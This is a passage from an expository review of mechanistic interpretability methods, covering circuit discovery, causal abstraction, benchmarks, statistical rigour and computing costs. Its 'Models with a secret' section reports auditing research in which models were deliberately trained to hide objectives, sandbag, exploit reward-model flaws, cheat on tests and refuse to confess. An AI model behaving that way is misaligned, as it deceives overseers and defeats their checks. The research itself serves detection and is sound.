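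Some of these counts probably reflect a lenient standard. The gate method lets a researcher read any value of 1 or more as "on". By that standard, "at least one, minus both" would pass as an explanation of the small XOR network worked out by hand at the start, even though it gets the value of h1 wrong.

Stricter standards don't help if the experiment can't separate the candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0:

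| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only unit A, the circuit with only unit B and the circuit with both all match the network. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it, because the two units are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 separates the candidates, and only the circuit with both units still matches the network. In a large model, redundant routes may exist only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

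### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then chooses a rule that translates a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for that variable. They run the network on one input, replace those coordinates with their values from another input, translate back, and finish the run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

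Researchers usually restrict the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to a rotation or something similarly simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, then under some assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at each layer some activation leads to each possible output.

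The result holds because the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a layer's activation is 3, 8, 5 or 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A lookup table can translate 1 as "both on" and the other three as "not both", whether or not the rest of the network uses that distinction. After the swap, the translation back only has to choose an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts, and the result assumes that one exists. The network only needs to have a distinct activation for each input and some activation that leads to each output. A probe with hidden units can mislead in a similar way, by computing XOR when the network hasn't.

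The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names occur. With a flexible translation, they reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. The largest Pythia model they tested began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet a flexible translation matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to this accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own ability more closely.

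This makes the restriction to rotations look sensible, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify it. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated form, a rotation will miss it. Testing on new data offers some protection. The flexible translation did badly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, presumably because it had memorised the training names. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, and training may not find it. On a simpler task, there was one candidate algorithm that none of the team's trained translations could match more than about half the time.

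### Repeating an analysis on the same model

Circuits can change even when the model and the task stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits vary partly because a connection matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's true effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. When the team estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

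They then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. This is called bootstrapping, and it imitates the effect of having collected slightly different data. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The average overlap was 0.56, which is what two circuits with 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the team paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks.

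Changing the analysis could matter much more. One task was to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the same search method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model on nearly the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%, so either would have looked equally convincing in a paper.

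Freedom to choose the analysis creates another multiple-comparisons problem. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, because noise would also make them unstable. Their index also counts every connection equally, so it could hide a stable core surrounded by connections that vary.

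Sometimes the circuit found changes because the model processes some inputs differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging over both templates would produce a circuit that the model may not use for either.

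Circuits with different connections can still perform the same function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of prompt variants from four tasks. In seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. The median overlap in connections was 0.45 for these pairs, only slightly lower than the 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits worked on each other's prompts. The number of shared connections is evidently a poor guide to whether two circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes circuits that differ in structure but implement the same computation.

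Other failures to repeat have more ordinary causes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluated interpretability research done by AI agents, including attempts to replicate known results. Checks on how well the code ran failed 60% of the time, often because of missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. In one replication, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%.

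### Other seeds, sizes and stages of training

Repeating an analysis on the same model doesn't show whether another model would learn the same mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models throughout training, notes that someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small typically doesn't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a copy trained from a different random seed. It cites work by Rivière and Trott in which the seed affected which layers contained the most important heads for telling apart a word's senses.

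Broader descriptions seem to survive such changes better than lists of parts. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even as the components carrying it out changed. They also cite evidence that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different individual features but cover much the same subspaces. This consistency has limits, since removing apparent name movers from one billion-parameter model improved its performance. A claim that some heads copy names may therefore carry over to a new model more often than a claim about a particular head, but researchers still have to check it.

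### Null models and tests for circuits

A null model is a comparison system that is known to lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for. Brain researchers can't build a brain with normal anatomy and random connections, but anyone with a network's files can do the equivalent. Different null models answer different questions:

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
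| Random layers, trained word vectors | Do the layers add anything to what the word vectors contain? |
| An earlier checkpoint from training | Does the mechanism appear when the ability does? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method find a pattern in meaningless labels? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B null models, then calculates

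p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 null models, p can be as low as 0.0099. Many null models need no retraining, and tests that shuffle labels can reuse stored activations.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces tests designed specifically for circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is still related to the full model's performance. The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. The researcher adds random paths to the circuit, measures how much the score changes when part of one is removed, and uses those changes as a baseline for judging the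 circuit's own connections. Because this involves testing many connections, the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction.

The team applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two that designers had hard-coded into models passed all three. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing documentation in computer code passed only minimality. The circuits for the John and Mary task and the later-years task failed all three. The four circuits that were not hard-coded were still very different from random subnetworks, and in two cases the team could remove 20% of the connections with little effect.

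Neither passing nor failing is conclusive. A circuit passes if there is no clear evidence against it, which is more likely when there are few prompts. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the full model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, even though it would be good enough for many purposes.

Researchers can also report how uncertain a circuit is. Méloux and colleagues suggest using at least 100 bootstrap samples and, tentatively, requiring an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Their own average was 0.56, which is below that threshold. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to find circuits with stability guarantees, in response to evidence that swapping a few equivalent examples can substantially change the result.

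### What changed in brain imaging

The salmon was one of several warnings that led neuroscientists to re-examine their statistics. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups had reached different results when they studied the same question with the same brain-imaging dataset. Each group could defend a different sequence of analysis choices, so the results could differ without anyone making an obvious mistake. Interpretability researchers could run the same exercise more easily, since every team can have an exact copy of the network as well as the data.

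Other studies found that common software procedures produced too many false positives, that samples were often too small, and that some analyses were circular. In a circular analysis, a researcher searches for the brain regions most strongly correlated with a trait and then reports that correlation from the same data. The regions are selected partly because noise happened to raise their correlation, so the reported figure is too high. Choosing a circuit's attention heads and measuring its faithfulness on the same prompts has the same flaw. Arora and colleagues avoided it in their study of neuron circuits by testing the chosen neurons on new sentences.

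Psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, and in a registered report a journal reviews the plan at that stage. For a circuit study, the plan could specify the prompts, the corruption, the score and the threshold for including a connection. It would also show how many analyses were planned. Preregistration is better suited to confirming a finding than to the exploratory work that first suggests it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposed standards.

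### Are several explanations a problem?

Some researchers doubt that it matters if several explanations fit, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and don't need to choose between them. Williams and colleagues argue that the splitting of SAE features looks like a defect only if you expect a single correct set of features. When Makelov and colleagues showed that subspace patching can work through a path the network doesn't normally use, defenders of a related method replied that that method's explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the network.

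The two formulations in physics give the same predictions everywhere, but two circuits may have been shown to agree only on the prompts and interventions in one experiment, which weakens the comparison. In the network with two copying units, "A only" and "B only" both predict every ordinary output, so either is good enough for predicting those outputs. But an engineer who relied on "A only" and disabled A to stop the copying would find that it continued through B. The experiment on ordinary inputs supports a more modest and useful conclusion, that A may be enough, B may be enough, and nobody has yet tested whether the network uses both.

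## How can a method be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

One way to test a method is to apply it to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this with a microprocessor. They knew how the chip carries out instructions, so they could tell that most standard analyses had missed it. Nobody has a complete account of an ordinary language model to check against, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

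### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without a familiar object to point it at. The paper's compiler, also called Tracr, turns short programs into the weights of working transformers, which gives researchers networks whose mechanisms are already known. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Operations on individual tokens become MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other tokens become attention heads.

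One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it works as follows:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first MLP layer computes the middle row, the second attention layer averages it to get the bottom row, and the other two layers do nothing. A method for finding circuits should therefore return exactly the two working layers.

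Compiled models are unusually easy to read because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features overlap (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, *InterpBench*, 2024). Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was also nearly always right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stored each token's destination as a set of on-off values, one per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but the team no longer knew exactly how it worked. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

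### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained networks to follow a known circuit instead of compiling them. Their training program pairs parts of the network with parts of the circuit. It replaces the value of a network part with the value that part takes on another input, does the same to the paired circuit part, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ.

An earlier version of this training left a loophole. Suppose part A should compute 3x + 2, but parts B = x and C = −x also add to the output. B and C cancel, so the output is always right, and swapping A also gives the right result. But changing B alone still changes the output. When x is 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, and giving B its value for x = 2 changes this to 6. The stricter version also swaps parts outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output.

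The collection has 86 small transformers, including one that follows a simplified version of the circuit for the John and Mary sentences. Because the true connections are known, researchers can score a method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true connection above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 16 of the models, ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly.

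That last result may reflect the networks more than the method. Attribution patching depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small ones, possibly because the team had trained the networks until they followed the circuit perfectly. Each network also runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. The team still argues that a method that fails on these networks won't give faithful results on large models. This seems too strong, since ordinary training may not produce such small gradients.

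These tests mostly check whether a method finds the right parts, not whether anyone can say what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the InterpBench networks to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts do, and describes itself as the first benchmark to do so.

### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include the John and Mary sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The team chose the last two because researchers had hardly studied them. Anyone can submit a method, and the final scores come from private test examples.

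Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB uses faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that a circuit reproduces. A method's score shouldn't depend on one choice of circuit size, so the team measured faithfulness f at sizes k from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and calculated two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Suppose faithfulness f is 1.5 for circuits with up to half the connections and 1 for larger ones. CPR is then 1.25 and CMD is 0.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit omits parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A high CPR shows that a method finds parts that help produce the right answer, while a CMD near 0 shows that its circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of parts that work against that answer.

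The table gives some of the results. The first column of scores comes from a network that the team trained to follow a known circuit, and higher scores are better. The other columns contain CMD scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
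| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The version with integrated gradients did best on average across both measures. Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 small but worse than random circuits on the network with a known circuit, so success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the other. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given exact patching too few examples because it is so slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

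*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB. A submission that discarded connections with inconsistent effects had especially strong CMD scores, and one that combined several methods had the best CPR scores. But the first did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD score of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. On several other combinations of task and model, the best CMD scores were already 0.02 or lower, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart.

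The choice of measure mattered even more in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), which compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with one called MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. JuntaLearner's circuits matched the model more closely, with an average CMD of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr. JuntaLearner's circuits are therefore better for understanding how the model works, even though MAttr's are better at producing the right answer.

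### Looking for a variable that may not exist

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a particular intermediate quantity. In 17 + 25, a person carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but in 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If a researcher has found where a model stores the carry, copying the value stored there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

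The leading method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations that makes these swaps work. Mueller and colleagues compared it with selecting SAE features, selecting the activation's original coordinates, and swapping the whole activation. These are the average scores over layers in Gemma-2, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the right option | Country of a city |
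|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 57 (67) |
| Original coordinates | 63 (84) | 53 (65) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 49 (56) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 49 (57) |

SAE features did no better than the original coordinates, which MIB calls "neurons". In most of these tests, the "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the result doesn't settle whether SAE features or MLP hidden units make better units. DAS also had an advantage because it fitted its directions to the variable being tested, while the SAEs learned their features without any information about the test.

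No method found the carry reliably. DAS averaged 54% in Llama, and all the methods were at chance in Gemma-2. The methods may have failed, or the models may not carry at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, seems to add along parallel paths instead. When a benchmark tests for a variable that a person proposed, a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the person guessed wrong about the model.

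High scores can also mislead. In the 2025 competition, one team added nonlinear steps to DAS and raised its average score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, much as a flexible translation can match an algorithm to a random network.

### Testing the tests for SAEs

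*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Most earlier work had judged SAEs by how well they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones, were slightly worse than the other designs by that standard. But they did best on five of the eight measures, mainly those for detecting concepts and keeping them separate.

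One measure, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. A program removes the SAE features that matter most to the probe for nurses, then checks whether this harms that probe more than the others. Another measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), uses a probe trained on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, and tests whether removing the features linked to gender corrects the probe.

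Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the benchmark's measures. He first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the TPP score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The difference between two single scores has to exceed about

2.78 × √2 × 0.021 ≈ 0.08

before it is reliable at the 95% level. That is nearly as large as the score itself. With 500 features removed, TPP and SCR had a different problem, in that both scores got worse as training continued. Anyone who trusted them would conclude that training makes an SAE worse.

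Chanin also used artificial activations made by adding up features from a known list of 16,384, so he could measure how well each SAE had recovered them. When many features were removed, SCR scores became negatively correlated with this measure of recovery. The results may not carry over to real models, because the artificial activations were built as sums of sparse features, and researchers still disagree about how far real activations fit that description.

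The most reliable measure was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of the original 5. It could distinguish very different SAEs but did poorly on variants of the same design, the comparison researchers usually make. On several measures, including some versions of TPP and SCR, training four variants from each of three seeds gave a different winner for each seed, so a researcher who had trained each variant only once would have picked a winner largely by luck.

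### Comparison with simple rivals

A method can work and still be worse than something much simpler. *AxBench* (2025) compared SAEs with simple alternatives at detecting concepts and steering models. In steering, a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. The obvious rival is to ask for the concept in the prompt, and this did best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the strongest methods was a difference in means:

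d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

The dot product of a new activation with the vector d then gives a score for the concept. This needs labelled examples but no dictionary of features. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. When they used supervision to select and label the features, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model. Features chosen only by the interpretability-based parts of their procedure also had surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels. This suggests that the SAEs already contained useful directions and that the original poor results were partly due to how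 features were chosen and labelled. But much of the appeal of SAEs is that they find features without labelled examples, and performing nearly as well as LoRA would still be worse than prompting.

AxBench is a better test of usefulness than of understanding. Prompting a model to mention bridges works very well, but it reveals nothing about how the model represents bridges. Sparse autoencoders could do worse than other methods on every steering task and still help researchers find something they hadn't thought to ask about.

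### Models with a secret

Auditing games test this ability more directly. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to discover it without being told what to look for. In a game that Anthropic researchers reported in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Access therefore helped, but the game doesn't separate the value of looking inside the model from that of searching its training data. In another 2025 game, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, and auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones.

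Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which allowed thousands of trials. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

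The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses, and a trial counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the success rates:

| Available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
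| Chat, plus many answers whose first words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. In each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

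The usefulness of tools for looking inside the target model depended on how the team had trained it. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points.

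Internal tools did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 trials. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with SAE features, where features related to AI governance led it to ask about the subject. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, but in 15 with each of two text-only tools. In another case, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the internal tools helped, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue.

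The agent sometimes had the right evidence and missed its significance. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The results depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a more capable investigator might have made better use of the same features. On this benchmark, internal tools added little beyond what good questioning could reveal, but that doesn't show they are useless.

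Hidden behaviours also differ in how hard they are to catch. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model that sabotages its work openly. Such a model is much easier to catch than one trained to hide what it does.

### How a field can overfit to its tests

Researchers who repeatedly adjust their methods to improve a score can end up with methods that work only on the test. Noise alone can cause this. Suppose someone compares ten equally good SAEs using a measure as noisy as TPP with 50 features removed. The winner will score about 0.03 above the average by chance, which looks like an improvement of a third. Other researchers can then spend years refining the winning design, even though it was no better than the rest.

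Familiar tasks create another risk, because researchers develop new methods on the John and Mary sentences and then judge them on the same sentences. MIB's private test set guards against memorisation by including names and objects that don't appear in its public examples, but researchers could still design a method around a task with an unusually tidy circuit. The less-studied tasks are a better safeguard, as long as researchers don't tune their methods on those too.

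A tool tested on planted behaviours may detect traces of the planting. Asking a model to continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of trials. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession. Those 12 included their best example for SAEs, the model that opposed AI regulation. The gains from the tools largely disappeared on the hardest models. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

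Jonas and Kording's chip avoids part of this problem because its designers built it to run programs, not to test neuroscience. Their test was also more demanding than most benchmarks, because a method had to lead to an account of how the chip carries out instructions. A circuit can have an excellent faithfulness score and still not explain how the model gets its answer. InterpBench's networks are small enough for researchers to apply this standard now. They could ask someone who has not seen the original program to write it down from the method's output.

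## What do the experiments cost in computing, storage and labour?

Researchers can test every part of a network as small as those in InterpBench, but the models that people use allow many more possible experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so patching each head separately at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 32 × 32 × 100 = 102,400 runs.

A run takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 trillion for this prompt. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, manages about 500 trillion operations a second at half its peak speed. If a program processes many runs together to keep the chip busy, one pair of prompts takes roughly this long:

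| What the researcher patches | Runs | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer at each token | 3,200 | 10 seconds |
| Each head at each token | 102,400 | 5.5 minutes |
| Each MLP neuron at each token | 46 million | 41 hours |
| Each pair of heads, at any two tokens | 5.2 billion | 194 days |

Patching single heads is practical on one prompt, but averaging over 1,000 prompts would take about 91 hours. Patching pairs of heads takes far more computing, and researchers can't ignore pairs, because later parts of the network may compensate when only one head is missing.

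Attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effects of patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four forward passes. The same three passes give estimates for all 46 million combinations of neuron and token.

### Storing activations

Methods that learn features have to process a huge amount of text, because a feature that appears once in a million tokens appears only about 1,000 times in a billion. The residual stream of the same model has 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes each, one layer's activations for a billion tokens take up

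4,096 × 1,000,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 terabytes

All 32 layers take up 262 terabytes. The text itself needs only about 4 gigabytes, at four bytes per token.

Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its Gemma 2 models and released them for anyone to use. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report more than 400 SAEs in the main release and more than 2,000 in total, counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The main release has over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. The team saved about 22 petabytes (22,000 terabytes) of activations and used more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

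GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that would take about 35,000 hours on an H100 at the speed assumed above, and would cost about $70,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That cost excludes storage and salaries.

Reading the data back can also slow training. Using eight of Google's own chips, a dictionary of 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to train on each batch of 4,096 activation vectors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Each vector from Gemma 2 9B contains 3,584 numbers of four bytes, so the disks have to deliver 1.3 gigabytes per second to keep up with the chips. The team built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same stream of data.

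Instead of storing activations, researchers can rerun the language model whenever they need them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. That probably depends on owning the disks. Running 8 billion tokens through a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 80 H100 hours, or $160 at the same assumed price. Storing one layer's 110 terabytes for a month would cost $2,200 at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Someone renting both the GPUs and the storage would have to reuse the activations about 14 times in that month before storing them became cheaper.

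The successor covers the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the release, gives totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. That is about 37 times as many parameters as the largest model in the family has. The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, lists what the team trained. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total. Each layer has SAEs at three places, in two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, for both the base model and the chat version:

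188 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4,512 SAEs

The release also includes larger dictionaries for selected layers, as well as transcoders.

### How cost grows with features and layers

An SAE has two large matrices, one for reading features and one for writing them back. For a residual stream of width d and a dictionary of M features, the matrices contain 2dM weights. In Gemma 2 9B, a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 117 million weights, and one of a million features has 7.5 billion, nearly as many as the model itself. Lieberum and colleagues also trained the million-feature dictionaries on four times as much text, so each needed about 256 times as much computing as a 16,384-feature dictionary.

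Cross-layer transcoders grow faster still because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. A 16-layer model has 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 32-layer model has 528. Doubling the number of layers therefore almost quadruples the output weights, even if each layer keeps the same number of features.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder has about 20 billion weights, while the model it explains has little more than one billion. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, which would cost $272 at $2 per GPU-hour. The team reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding the numbers and compressing the files. The rounding added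 a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which matters to a researcher trying to tell the model's errors from the transcoder's.

Anthropic published estimates for two larger models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The second run costs 18 times as much as the first, although its model is only about four times larger. It uses 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, and the model's extra layers and width account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. At the assumed price, the two runs would cost about $420 and $7,700. A laboratory would normally need several runs to choose the settings.

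A program can skip much of this arithmetic because only a few features are active at each token. McDougall and colleagues used this to make computing grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The weights still have to fit in memory, and the team trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the others, it trained a related type of dictionary on just four layers.

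Even after a transcoder is trained, each new graph requires more computation. Anthropic's program runs one backward pass for every feature whose inputs it traces. If 200 features are active at each of 100 tokens, a complete graph takes about 20,000 backward passes. The program can save time by tracing the most influential features first and stopping early, but the computation required still limited the team's evaluation of its graphs to 260 prompts.

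### Searching for the smallest circuit

A model with 1,024 heads has 2^1024 possible sets of heads, a number with 309 digits, so nobody can find the smallest working circuit by trying them all, even with faster chips. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether a more efficient method could always find it. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks built from the same kind of layers as a transformer's MLPs.

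One question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known algorithm always finds one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on all inputs, because checking a single proposal can then require a search through the inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable.

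Researchers can get a weaker result with little computation by looking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. To find one, a program puts the parts in order and searches for the point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Each test halves the remaining range, so 1,000 parts take about 10 tests. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of useless parts.

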